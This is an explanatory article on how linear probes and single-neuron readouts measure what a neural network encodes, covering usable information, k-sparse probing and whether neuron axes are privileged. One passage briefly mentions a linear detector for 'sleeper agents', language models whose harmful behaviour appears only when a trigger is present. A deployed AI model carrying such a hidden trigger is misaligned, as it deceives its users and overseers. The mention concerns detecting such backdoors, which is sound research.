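# Linear probes and distributed neural codes: when a readout understates what a network encodes

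## Neurons, directions and probes: the background

A linear probe is a simple statistical model that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to find out what the network encodes. They give the network inputs with known properties, such as sentences that readers have marked as positive or negative, record the numbers inside one layer, and test whether a weighted sum of those numbers predicts the property. Another common method is to examine one neuron at a time and look for inputs that make it respond. The two methods can give very different results for the same layer, often because the information lies along a direction that combines several neurons and not along any single neuron's axis.

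### Activations, units and directions

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called the layer's activation vector. Each number belongs to one unit, or neuron. A layer with 768 units gives a vector with 768 entries, which can be pictured as a point in a space with 768 dimensions. Each unit has its own axis in that space, the direction along which only that unit's number changes. Most directions are not axes, and moving along them changes many units at once.

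A feature is a property of the input that a study tries to read from the activations, such as the sentiment of a sentence or the position of an object. Usage varies, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, reserves the word for structures in the activation space that also influence the network's behaviour. A probing study usually still has to find out whether what it reads has that influence.

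In an axis-aligned code, a feature varies along one unit's axis, so one neuron is enough to read it. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) called the simplest case, with one computing element for each entity, a "local representation", and acknowledged that it is easy to understand and build. In a distributed code, a feature is spread over many units, and no single unit carries it. Each neuron also takes part in many concepts, according to lecture slides from the University of Toronto. A research note from Anthropic includes intermediate cases among four example codes for coloured shapes, taken from Thorpe (1989): local, semi-local, semi-distributed and highly distributed.

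One way to turn an axis-aligned code into a distributed one is to rotate the activation vectors about the origin. This changes every unit's activations but preserves the distances and angles between the vectors. In some layers, the network's output can also stay the same. Elhage, Hume and colleagues pointed out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that applying a random linear transformation to a model's word embeddings and undoing it in the next set of weights produces an identical model with completely different axes.

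### Probes and their scores

The word "probe" in this sense comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who compared their classifiers to thermometers placed at many points in a network. The comparison fits because the network stays frozen: training adjusts the probe's weights and nothing else. For a feature with several categories, their probe computes

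$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

where $h$ is the activation vector, $W$ and $b$ are the numbers that the probe learns, and the softmax function turns the results into probabilities. With two categories this comes down to a weighted sum and a threshold. For a numerical feature the probe is ordinary linear regression. In either case the score that counts is the one on examples outside the probe's training data.

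Studies of neurons and probes often report accuracy, correlation or R². Accuracy is the share of examples that the readout gets right. It means little without the score for guessing, because if nine sentences in ten are positive, a rule that always answers "positive" reaches 90%. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities, such as a unit's activation and a feature's value, follow a straight line. R², the coefficient of determination, is the share of the feature's variance that the predictions account for. For a straight-line prediction from one unit, it equals the squared correlation.

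AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a readout gives a higher score to a randomly chosen example with the feature than to a randomly chosen example without it. Ties count half, and guessing gives 0.5. Barez and colleagues describe a linear detector for "sleeper agents", language models with a harmful behaviour that appears only when a trigger is in the input. The detector's AUROC was above 99%, which means that it scored the triggered input above the ordinary one in more than 99% of randomly chosen pairs. AUROC does not measure the rate of false alarms at any particular threshold.

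### Present, accessible, used

*Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, reports that researchers have taken a good probe score to show several things, including the quality of a representation, the readability of its information and the ease of extracting it. They have often taken a poor score to show that the information is missing. These interpretations involve at least three separate questions: whether the information is present, whether a given kind of readout can extract it, and whether the network uses it.

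Presence has a standard measure, mutual information. Write $Y$ for the feature and $Z$ for the activations. The entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the feature in bits (a fair coin has one bit), and the mutual information is the part of that uncertainty that a perfect observer of the activations would lose:

$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z).$$

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that probing should estimate the mutual information between a representation and a property $Y$. Subtracting any probe's average log-loss (the penalty for giving low probability to the right answer) from the entropy $H(Y)$ gives a lower bound on this quantity. One should therefore always choose the best-performing probe, however complicated, because it gives the tightest bound.

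But the argument also has an awkward consequence, as Pimentel and colleagues showed. Activations are a function of the input, and no computation can add information about $Y$ that the input lacked. So the activations of BERT, a much-studied language model, cannot contain more information about a word's part of speech than the plain sentence does. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) gave a more extreme example. If every possible sentence is assigned its own integer, the integer has the same mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's activations have, even though nobody would choose to work from the integers. Hewitt and colleagues concluded that mutual information is the wrong target for probing.

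The usual replacement comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their starting example is a pile of intercepted encrypted messages, which contain the enemy's plans in full and are useless to anyone who cannot break the cipher. They therefore fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of readouts that the observer may use, and define the usable information as

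$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z),$$

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[z](y)\right].$$

Here $f[z](y)$ is the probability that readout $f$ gives to the true value $y$ after receiving the activations $z$. The second line is the lowest average log-loss that any readout in the family $\mathcal{V}$ can reach, and the term with $\varnothing$ is the same quantity when the readout receives no activations. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If it contains only linear predictions with Gaussian noise of a fixed size, usable information is proportional to R² times the variance of the feature.

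Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow as a network computes. Alain and Bengio trained linear probes at successive points of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to predict which category of object an image showed. Across six consecutive points with 1,024 channels each, the probes' error fell from 77% to 51%. Each probe received one pooled number per channel, so comparisons between points with different numbers of channels are less clean. The later activations are computed from the earlier ones, so they cannot hold more information about the category, but a linear probe can extract more of it from them.

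A readout score cannot show whether the network uses the information, because activations may contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Testing whether the network uses it requires intervening on the activations. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), a linear readout often recovered a term's broader category reasonably well from the language model Qwen3 14B, but the directions it found gave only weak control over the words the model predicted.

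### The ladder of readouts

In practice, the choice of $\mathcal{V}$ usually comes down to a few families of increasing power:

1. one unit, with a threshold or a straight-line fit;
2. a weighted sum of $k$ units, or $k$-sparse probe;
3. a weighted sum of all units, the ordinary linear probe;
4. a nonlinear function of all units, usually a small neural network.

Each family contains the one before it, since a probe can always set some of its weights to zero. Xu and colleagues proved that enlarging the family never raises the smallest achievable log-loss, so usable information stays the same or rises with each larger family. This result applies to the best readout in each family, but a real probe is trained on a limited number of examples. The more flexible the probe is (the more complicated the functions it can learn), the more easily it fits chance patterns in those examples.

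Differences between probes' scores are often more informative than any single score. If one unit does badly and the full linear probe does well, the feature is spread over several units. If the linear probe does badly and a small neural network does well, the code may be nonlinear. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) proposed this interpretation when comparing the two kinds of probe on object positions. But the small network may instead have computed the feature from other information in the activations. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of probe family as a hypothesis about the form in which a layer holds the feature, which seems right.

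### A rotated code with two units

The smallest example needs two units and two features. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. If unit 1 simply equalled $s_1$ and unit 2 equalled $s_2$, the code would be axis-aligned and either feature would be legible from one neuron. Now rotate it by 45 degrees:

$$h_1 = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

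There are four equally likely cases.

| $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0 | √2 |
| +1 | −1 | √2 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | −√2 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −√2 |

Suppose a researcher records only $h_1$ and wants to infer $s_1$. Half the time $h_1$ is √2 or −√2, and its sign gives the answer. The other half it is 0, which is equally likely under either value of $s_1$, so the researcher has to guess at random. The best possible accuracy is therefore 75%. Recording $h_1$ reduces the uncertainty about $s_1$ from 1 bit to an average of 0.5 bit, so the unit carries 0.5 bit of information about $s_1$. The same is true of the second unit.

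A linear probe that reads both units avoids this problem. Since $h_1 + h_2 = \sqrt{2}\,s_1$, a probe with equal weights always recovers $s_1$. Subtracting the first unit from the second recovers $s_2$ in the same way.

| Readout of $s_1$ | Accuracy | Correlation | R² | AUROC | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| guessing | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| $h_1$ alone | 75% | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.5 bit |
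| linear probe on both units | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |

The middle row describes a single neuron, which looks either half informative or nearly perfect depending on the column. At 30 degrees, the sign of $h_1$ still matches $s_1$ in all four cases, so accuracy stays at 100% even though the correlation has dropped to 0.87. At 45 degrees, accuracy is 75% because $h_1$ is zero in two of the four cases.

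The loss gets much worse with more units. If a rotation spreads each of 100 independent features of this kind evenly over 100 units, any one unit's correlation with a given feature has a magnitude of only 0.1, and the best guess from that unit is right about 54% of the time. Someone checking neurons one by one would probably report that the layer does not encode the feature, even though a linear probe on the whole layer recovers it perfectly.

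If a probe with weights $w$ reads a feature from $h$, and a rotation $R$ turns $h$ into $Rh$, then a probe with weights $Rw$ produces the same outputs, because rotating two vectors together does not change their dot product $w \cdot h$. Rotation therefore disrupts readouts of single units but does not change the performance of the best linear probe on the whole layer. When a whole-layer linear probe fails, the cause must be something else, such as too few training examples, a nonlinear code, or superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by using overlapping directions.

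The same two units contain an example of that last case. Let the feature be whether $s_1$ and $s_2$ agree. The two agreeing cases lie on the $h_2$ axis, the two disagreeing cases lie on the $h_1$ axis, and no straight line separates the pairs. The best linear threshold gets three of the four cases right, the same 75% as before, but the linearly usable information is now 0 bits, although the full bit is present. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes this combination of high total and low usable information as typical of what a highly nonlinear code can produce. A nonlinear rule needs only one neuron here, because $s_1$ and $s_2$ agree exactly when $h_1$ is zero.

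### What a claim has to name

Much of this work assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions in activation space. In Elhage and colleagues' formulation, each feature $i$ has a direction $W_i$, and the activation vector is the sum of the feature values $x_i$, each multiplied by its direction: $x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$ The features can be complicated functions of the input, since only the map from feature values to activations has to be linear.

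*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, September 2026) found that the literature had not consistently treated the hypothesis as one that evidence could refute. The strong version is that networks represent all their features linearly, and it has counterexamples, such as language models that place the days of the week on a circle. The weak version is only that networks represent some features linearly. No counterexample can refute it, because a defender can always reply that the claim doesn't cover the feature in question.

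Their remedy, Definition 4 of the survey, ties each claim to one setting. Fix a model, a location in it such as a layer, a feature, and a distribution of inputs, in practice a dataset. Fix also a loss and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The feature is linearly represented in that setting if there are weights $W$ and a bias $b$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\ell\big(W h(x) + b,\; y(x)\big)\right] \le \varepsilon,$$

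where $h(x)$ is the activation vector for input $x$, $y(x)$ is the feature's true value and $\ell$ is the loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong category and 0 for a right one, the left side is one minus the accuracy, and a tolerance of 0.05 asks for a probe that is right 95% of the time. This covers what Lee and colleagues call the formation of a representation. A claim about use needs a further specification, namely an intervention on the activations and the change in output that ought to follow.

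The condition in that formula is weaker than Elhage and colleagues' weighted sum. It requires only that a linear probe can recover the feature, so "linearly accessible" is the more exact term. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) argues that neither property guarantees the other. A probe can succeed on a rich nonlinear expansion of the input, where the feature is one of many possible readouts, and it can fail on a truly linear representation under superposition.

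Whether a linear probe succeeds can depend on how the feature is defined. Lee and colleagues retell an example involving a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, which looks like evidence for a nonlinear code. Linear probes on the same model for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% at the fourth layer. Colour depends jointly on whose piece it is and whose turn it is, just as agreement depends jointly on $s_1$ and $s_2$, which would explain the gap. A report that didn't name the feature could therefore cite real probe scores to claim either that the model linearly encodes the board or that it does not.

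## Reading one neuron or a small set of neurons

To read a feature from a single neuron, a researcher runs labelled inputs through the network, records the activation of every unit in a layer, and picks the unit that tracks the feature most closely. For a numerical feature, this is usually the unit with the strongest correlation, positive or negative. For a yes-or-no feature, it can be the unit whose average activation differs most between inputs with and without the feature. A straight-line fit or a threshold then turns that unit's activation into a prediction.

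Finding the best ten units to read together is much harder, because a layer of 1,024 units contains about 3.3 × 10²³ sets of ten, too many to train a probe on each. The general problem of finding the best set is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly.

Ranking units individually and keeping the top ten can miss the best set of ten. Suppose unit A's activation is the feature plus an unrelated fluctuation, and unit B's activation is that fluctuation alone. B is uncorrelated with the feature, so it ranks near the bottom, yet subtracting B from A recovers the feature exactly. Ranking can also select redundant units, since two units with identical activations get identical scores and the second adds no information.

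### Ways around the search

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, compared several ways of choosing the units for k-sparse probes of language models. They first kept only the 1,024 units whose average activations differed most between the classes. Some methods then ranked these units. Adaptive thresholding trains a probe on many units, drops those with the smallest weights, retrains on the rest and repeats. Optimal sparse probing can find a provably best set, but only for small k. Even for small k, they gave it only the 50 most promising units and a limit of 60 seconds, which it often reached.

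They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of true positives that it finds). A perfect probe scores 1. These are averages over many models and features, each taken at its best layer:

| How the units were chosen | F1 with 1 unit | F1 with 8 units | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| at random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
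| difference in class averages | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| weights of a larger linear probe | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The crude ranking takes almost no compute and comes within two points of the best method. More surprisingly, eight units picked at random reach 0.755, so a respectable score from a handful of neurons is weak evidence that those neurons are special.

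Greedy selection handles the case of units A and B better. It adds one unit at a time, always the one that most improves the probe in combination with the units already chosen, so it would find B once it had A. But it trains a new probe for every remaining unit at each step, so choosing 50 of the 768 units in a layer of BERT requires training more than 37,000 probes.

Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, found a probe that needs training only once. ("Intrinsic probing" is their term for asking where and how a layer holds a feature, in addition to whether a probe can extract it.) For each value $v$ of the feature, such as past or present tense, they fit a multivariate Gaussian distribution to the activation vectors, with mean $\mu_v$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_v$. Bayes' rule then turns these distributions into a prediction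 from any subset $C$ of the units:

$$p(v \mid h_C) = \frac{p(v)\,\mathcal{N}(h_C;\, \mu_{v,C}, \Sigma_{v,C})}{\sum_{v'} p(v')\,\mathcal{N}(h_C;\, \mu_{v',C}, \Sigma_{v',C})}$$

Deleting the entries for units outside $C$ gives $\mu_{v,C}$ and $\Sigma_{v,C}$, so the greedy search can test thousands of subsets without refitting. However, the method assumes that the data are Gaussian, and some units do not follow a Gaussian distribution. The probe is also nonlinear, because each value has its own covariance matrix and the boundary between two values can be curved. Its scores therefore should not be plotted on the same curve as those of k-sparse linear probes.

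Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) dropped the Gaussian assumption in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*. They trained one probe, linear in their main experiments, while repeatedly drawing random subsets of units and setting all the others to zero. The subset is the "latent variable" of the title. The training objective averages over possible subsets, and five random draws per step approximate that average. The trained probe's single set of weights works tolerably for any subset, so greedy selection takes little compute.

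Sharing weights across subsets lowers the probe's estimate of how much each subset encodes. Stańczak and colleagues measured this effect by retraining a separate probe for each subset in six test cases. With 50 randomly chosen units, the better version of the shared probe removed 21% of the uncertainty about the feature, and the retrained probes removed 36%. With 500 units, the figures were 77% and 79%. The method therefore most understates the information in small sets, which people usually want to study. The Gaussian probe had a worse problem. Given all 768 units, it made such confident mistakes that its average information estimate was hugely negative, although it often had the better accuracy.

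### A feature spread over 1,024 units

None of these methods can help much if the feature has no small set of units to find. Take 1,024 independent features $s_i$, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a rotation that gives every unit an equal share of every feature:

$$h_j = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{1024} \varepsilon_{ij}\, s_i, \qquad \varepsilon_{ij} = \pm 1.$$

The factor 1/32, about 0.031, is one over the square root of 1,024 and also the size of the correlation between any unit and any feature. The best guess of a feature's sign from one unit is right 51.2% of the time.

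Because the units are uncorrelated with one another, their contributions to R² simply add up. Each accounts for 1/1,024 of the feature's variance, so the best linear probe on any k units has

$$R^2 = \frac{k}{1024}.$$

The accuracies below treat the other features' combined contribution as normally distributed noise.

| Units read | Correlation | R² | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.031 | 0.001 | 51.2% |
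| 10 | 0.099 | 0.010 | 54.0% |
| 100 | 0.313 | 0.098 | 62.9% |
| 512 | 0.707 | 0.500 | 84.1% |
| 922 | 0.949 | 0.900 | 99.9% |
| 1,024 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

A probe that reads 100 units accounts for less than a tenth of the variance. A probe needs 922 units to reach an R² of 0.9 but only about 637 to reach 90% accuracy, so "the number of neurons that encode the feature" depends on the score and the cut-off as well as on the network.

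### Choosing and scoring on different data

So far the example has assumed that the researcher knows the correlations exactly. With 1,000 examples, the measured correlation of an irrelevant unit typically differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.032, which is as large as the real signal. The researcher also picks the best of 1,024 units, and the strongest correlation among 1,024 irrelevant units will be about 0.11 by chance.

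In the layer that encodes the feature, the neuron with the highest measured correlation would show about 0.13, roughly four times its true correlation. Both layers appear to contain a weakly informative neuron, but most of the apparent signal in each is due to chance.

Choosing the unit and the sign of its correlation on one set of examples, then scoring the unit on another, removes the bias. Chance correlations in the first set do not carry over to the second, so on average the irrelevant unit scores 0 and the relevant one 0.031. Measurement error remains, with a standard error of 0.032 if the second set also has 1,000 examples. The second set needs about 4,096 examples for the true correlation to be two standard errors above zero.

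A probe with weights to fit needs a third set of data. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues fitted their probe on each language's training data, chose units on the validation data and reported scores on the test data. Without separate sets, the score can rise steadily with k even in a layer that contains nothing relevant.

### Features in single neurons

Gurnee and colleagues used k-sparse probes to test for more than 100 features in seven Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The probes read neurons in the MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, the parts of each layer that apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately.

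For a broad property of a text, there was often a neuron, usually in the middle layers, that seemed to respond only to that property. One neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model was active on the word "return" only when the text was code in the programming language Go. Others responded to French text or patent documents. However, the researchers found no small set of neurons that showed whether a factual statement was false. A probe needed about 1,024 neurons to reach 90% accuracy, and they suspected that it was detecting the model's response to an unexpected word rather than falsehood itself.

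Two-word phrases such as "social security" fell in between. Many early-layer neurons separated a phrase almost perfectly from the comparison examples, which contained only one of its two words. But when Gurnee and colleagues tested these neurons on a much larger body of text, the neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases, which makes them polysemantic. Adding the activations of three such neurons isolated "social security" from nearly everything else, because all three responded to that phrase but had different other triggers.

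Whether a neuron looks dedicated to a feature can depend on the choice of negative examples. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron that identified the titles of arXiv papers with an F1 above 0.95. Titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which hardly ever appeared among the randomly sampled negatives.

On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per feature, but the trend varied by feature. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to read from a few neurons as models grew, while parts of speech and two-word phrases barely changed. For some simple properties of the text, the smallest models needed the fewest neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a large model can split a feature such as "all capital letters" into separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. The best single neuron then scores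 lower, even though the model makes finer distinctions.

Setting a French neuron to zero raised prediction error on French text by 8% in the smallest model but only 0.2% in the largest.

### Few dimensions, many neurons

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used their Gaussian probe to read grammatical attributes such as tense, number, gender and case from two kinds of word vector in 36 languages. FastText gives a word the same vector in every sentence, while BERT's vector for a word changes with the context. On average, fastText needed about 10 units and BERT about 35 of its 768 before further units added little. Two fastText units removed 31% of the uncertainty about an attribute, around twice as much as two BERT units. With 50 units from each, the gap shrank to about five percentage points.

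In the same study, the probe's accuracy for Latin was misleading. It averaged slightly more than 65% over attributes, but always guessing the most common value would have done equally well, and the information estimate was close to zero.

Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, distinguished the number of dimensions a feature occupies from the number of neurons those dimensions involve. Counting neurons alone conflates these two quantities. In the 1,024-unit example, the feature occupies one dimension, a single direction, and involves every neuron.

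To count dimensions, they trained a probe that compresses the activation vector to d weighted sums of the units and passes these to a small neural network. They looked for the smallest d that kept accuracy within five percentage points of the best result. For part of speech, with 45 possible tags, this d was between 4 and 10 at every layer they tested in BERT and in ELMo, an older language model.

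To count how many neurons a trained 10-dimensional probe needed, they switched off BERT's units one by one, each time choosing the unit whose removal hurt accuracy least. The probe needed more than half of the 768 units to stay within the same five points.

This seems to contradict the figure of about 35 units for BERT. Some of the gap probably comes from the features, since 45 part-of-speech tags are harder to tell apart than two or three tenses, and the studies also used different versions of BERT. I think the difference in their procedures matters more than either of these.

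Hernandez and Andreas did not retrain their probe after each deletion. A probe that spreads its weight over many similar units performs worse when some of them are deleted, even if the remaining units would be enough after retraining. They therefore call their count an upper bound and leave open whether a smaller set exists.

### Ranking quality, probe quality and use

Researchers use a probe to test a ranking of neurons, and the probe's strengths can hide the ranking's faults. To separate the quality of the ranking from that of the probe, Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested each ranking with both a linear and a Gaussian probe. They derived three rankings from the weights of a linear probe, the Gaussian method and the difference in class averages, and added reversed and random rankings for comparison. The tests covered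 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in multilingual BERT.

In almost half of the combinations, every proper ranking beat a random one, and the random ranking beat every reversed one. In the others, one probe with a random or even a reversed ranking outscored the other probe with its own best ranking. The higher-scoring probe was sometimes the Gaussian one and sometimes the linear one. A high score could therefore come from a good probe reading badly chosen neurons, so a fair comparison of rankings has to use the same probe for all of them.

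Antverg and Belinkov then changed the activations to see which rankings had found neurons that affect the model's output. For Spanish gender in layer 2, they shifted the 50 neurons with the largest difference in class averages towards the averages for the other gender. In 37% of cases, the model then predicted the same word with the wrong gender. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero never had that effect. The ranking by class averages usually trailed the others in the probing tests but did best in most of these interventions. However, the largest shifts were about eight times the difference between the averages, which may have produced activations that the model never reaches by itself.

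### The renewed case for MLP neurons

By 2023 many interpretability researchers had stopped treating single neurons as the unit of analysis. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and argues that better units exist. Much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders, which learn a new set of directions from the activations.

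In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reexamined the question with Llama 3.1 8B. An MLP block computes one activation per neuron, and a matrix then mixes these activations into the block's output. Earlier comparisons had mostly treated the entries of that output as the neurons, but Arora and colleagues used the activations before the mixing step.

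They tested subject–verb agreement, as in "the parents are" against "the parent is". They ranked neurons by estimated effect on the choice of verb, kept the top k and replaced the rest with their average activations. About 200 neurons, counted separately at each position in the sentence, preserved the model's preference for the right verb almost completely, and removing them almost eliminated it. In an initial comparison, sets drawn from the mixed outputs had to be about 100 times larger. With a better method of estimating each neuron's effect, the MLP activations were as compact as sparse autoencoders.

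Arora and colleagues counted the neurons needed to produce a behaviour, whereas k-sparse probing measures how many neurons are needed to read a feature. Their result therefore doesn't overturn the older probing results, but it does show that a code can look widely spread simply because a researcher read it after the mixing step. The next section covers why the axes before that step might be special.

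In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for such groups without choosing the behaviours in advance. They ran ten million prompts through the same family of models, linked neurons that were repeatedly important for the same prompts, and tested the resulting groups on new prompts.

After "an", one group of six neurons, spread over six layers, promotes words that begin with a vowel. Removing all six substantially changed the model's predictions on most prompts that ended in "an". Those six layers have 86,016 MLP neurons in total. With all of them switched off except the six and four others, the predictions were largely preserved. The four came from a set that ranks among the most important on more than a fifth of all prompts. Removing any one of the six had almost no effect, so a test of single neurons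 would have missed the group.

Groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of the new prompts, and for at least twelve layers' contributions on 3.3%. That is a lot for such small groups, but it leaves most prompts unexplained. Shilov and colleagues think some of the remaining prompts may involve computations that no small set of neurons performs, and that their search also missed some groups.

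Researchers disagree about what polysemantic neurons are. Shilov and colleagues credit Cammarata (2026) with proposing that much of the apparent jumble in what these neurons respond to comes from their generalising repeatedly across related patterns, which would make them worth studying directly. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even the neurons most strongly tied to one concept also respond to others, but different concepts tend to produce different ranges of activation with little overlap. If so, a single threshold is a poor way to read such a neuron. A concept whose activations fall in the middle of the neuron's range could have almost no correlation with the activation and still be easy to identify from it.

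### Reading a curve of score against k

Studies of small sets usually plot the held-out score against the number of neurons. If the curve starts high and stays flat, one neuron is enough to read the feature on that dataset. Other neurons may also carry the feature, but the curve would not show this, because adding a second copy does not improve the probe's score.

In the evenly spread example, R² rises in a straight line as units are added, because each unit adds the same amount. Real curves nearly always bend, but a random rotation also produces a bend, since it gives some units a larger share of the feature by chance and those units are selected first. With 1,024 units and perfect selection, the best tenth would supply about 44% of the R², and about 455 units would reach 0.9. A bend therefore suggests that a few neurons specialise in the feature only if it is sharper than the one a random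 rotation produces.

A low score at k = 1 with a high one at k = 3 also has more than one explanation. The layer may store the feature in overlapping polysemantic neurons, as with "social security", or the feature may be a combination of simpler ones. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female soccer player, which a model could represent with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for soccer. A model could likewise represent a broad category such as "athlete" with separate neurons for different sports. This last case is the easiest to recognise, because only one of the sport neurons should respond to each athlete.

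The height of the curve depends on both the search and the network. A ranking that overlooks unit B, or a shared probe that does badly on small sets, will make the code look more spread out than it is. Where possible, it helps to retrain an ordinary linear probe on the chosen units and plot the results alongside those for randomly chosen units.

Even a perfect score at k = 1 does not show that the network uses the neuron. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that tracked people's gender, their occupation and whether they were alive. When they switched these neurons off one at a time, the model's ability to classify people by those properties barely changed. Either an earlier layer had already computed the answer, or other neurons encoded it too.

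## Testing whether the neuron axes are special

Reading single neurons is useful only if a neuron's axis differs in some meaningful way from other directions in the activation space. A privileged basis is a set of axes that the network's design or training makes different from a random rotation of them. Researchers have disagreed for more than a decade about whether neuron axes form one.

The case against starts from the fact that later weights can undo a rotation. In a network with two sets of weights and no nonlinear functions, for any input $x$ and any rotation $O$,

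$$W_2 W_1 x = (W_2 O^{-1})(O W_1)\,x.$$

as Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, point out. Nothing in the task favours one set of neurons over the other. If real layers behave like this, a neuron's axis is an accident, and the distances and angles between activation vectors are all there is to describe. Polysemantic neurons fit this view well.

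Neuron axes may be special because real networks apply nonlinear functions to each neuron separately, and rotation changes what those functions do. Some cells in the brain's primary visual cortex respond to edges at particular orientations, and image classifiers regularly develop edge detectors in their first layer. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, randomly rotated the first-layer filters of the image classifier AlexNet, and the edge detectors almost entirely disappeared. Measures that depend only on distances and angles cannot distinguish the original layer from the rotated one.

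Khosla and Williams call the two positions the arbitrary basis hypothesis and the convergent basis hypothesis. Under the second, separately trained networks should end up with similar neurons as well as similar distances and angles.

### Two early experiments

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the images that most strongly activated a single unit with the images $x$ that gave the largest values of $v \cdot h(x)$ for a random direction $v$. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for a single unit shared a visible feature, such as a rounded lower stroke. The top images for random directions looked just as coherent, as they did for AlexNet with photographs. The researchers concluded that the space as a whole, rather than the individual units, carries the semantic information.

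Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, reached the opposite conclusion with a stricter measure. They used images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. They treated each unit's strongest activations, the top 0.5%, as a guess at where a concept appeared. They then divided the area where the guess and the label overlapped by the area that either covered. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if this ratio exceeded 0.04, and a layer's score was the number of different concepts its units detected.

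A random rotation of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer cut that score by 80%, and smaller rotations cut it by less. The rotated layer still contained all the information in the original. A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reported a significant drop in both networks it tested. For most concepts, the best single unit also beat the best linear combination from the rotated layer.

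The two results are probably compatible. Similar images tend to produce similar activation vectors, so the images at the far end of almost any direction will have something in common, and a person looking at ten of them can usually find it. To score in Bau and colleagues' test, a direction has to match a concept that people named in advance, across the whole dataset. Far fewer random directions meet this standard. The test depends on the list of concepts, since a unit that reliably detects something not on the list scores nothing.

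### What could privilege an axis

The most obvious reason the neuron axes might be special is a nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces negative activations with zero, so it turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and undoing the rotation gives back (1, −1). Rotating the activations before ReLU therefore changes what the network computes, and the next layer's weights generally cannot correct for the change.

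Brown and colleagues tested whether the neuron axes are special using a small image classifier with 92% accuracy. They rotated a layer's values just before the nonlinear function, froze that layer and retrained everything after it. Accuracy fell significantly. When they rotated and froze successive layers this way, accuracy fell about as much as if those layers had never been trained.

In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) trained small networks to reconstruct images, using a nonlinear function that acted along chosen directions, most of which did not coincide with the neuron axes. After training, the activations clustered around the chosen directions rather than the neuron axes. Bird measured a layer with no nonlinear function immediately before it, so the clustering had to come from the learned weights. This is good evidence that neuron axes are special because the nonlinear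 function usually acts along them.

Privileged axes may also help performance. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 image classifiers either to match a reference network's axes or to differ from them. The matching networks were more accurate, whichever layer they matched. However, the alignment score also reflects distances and angles, so training networks to differ may have damaged more than their axes.

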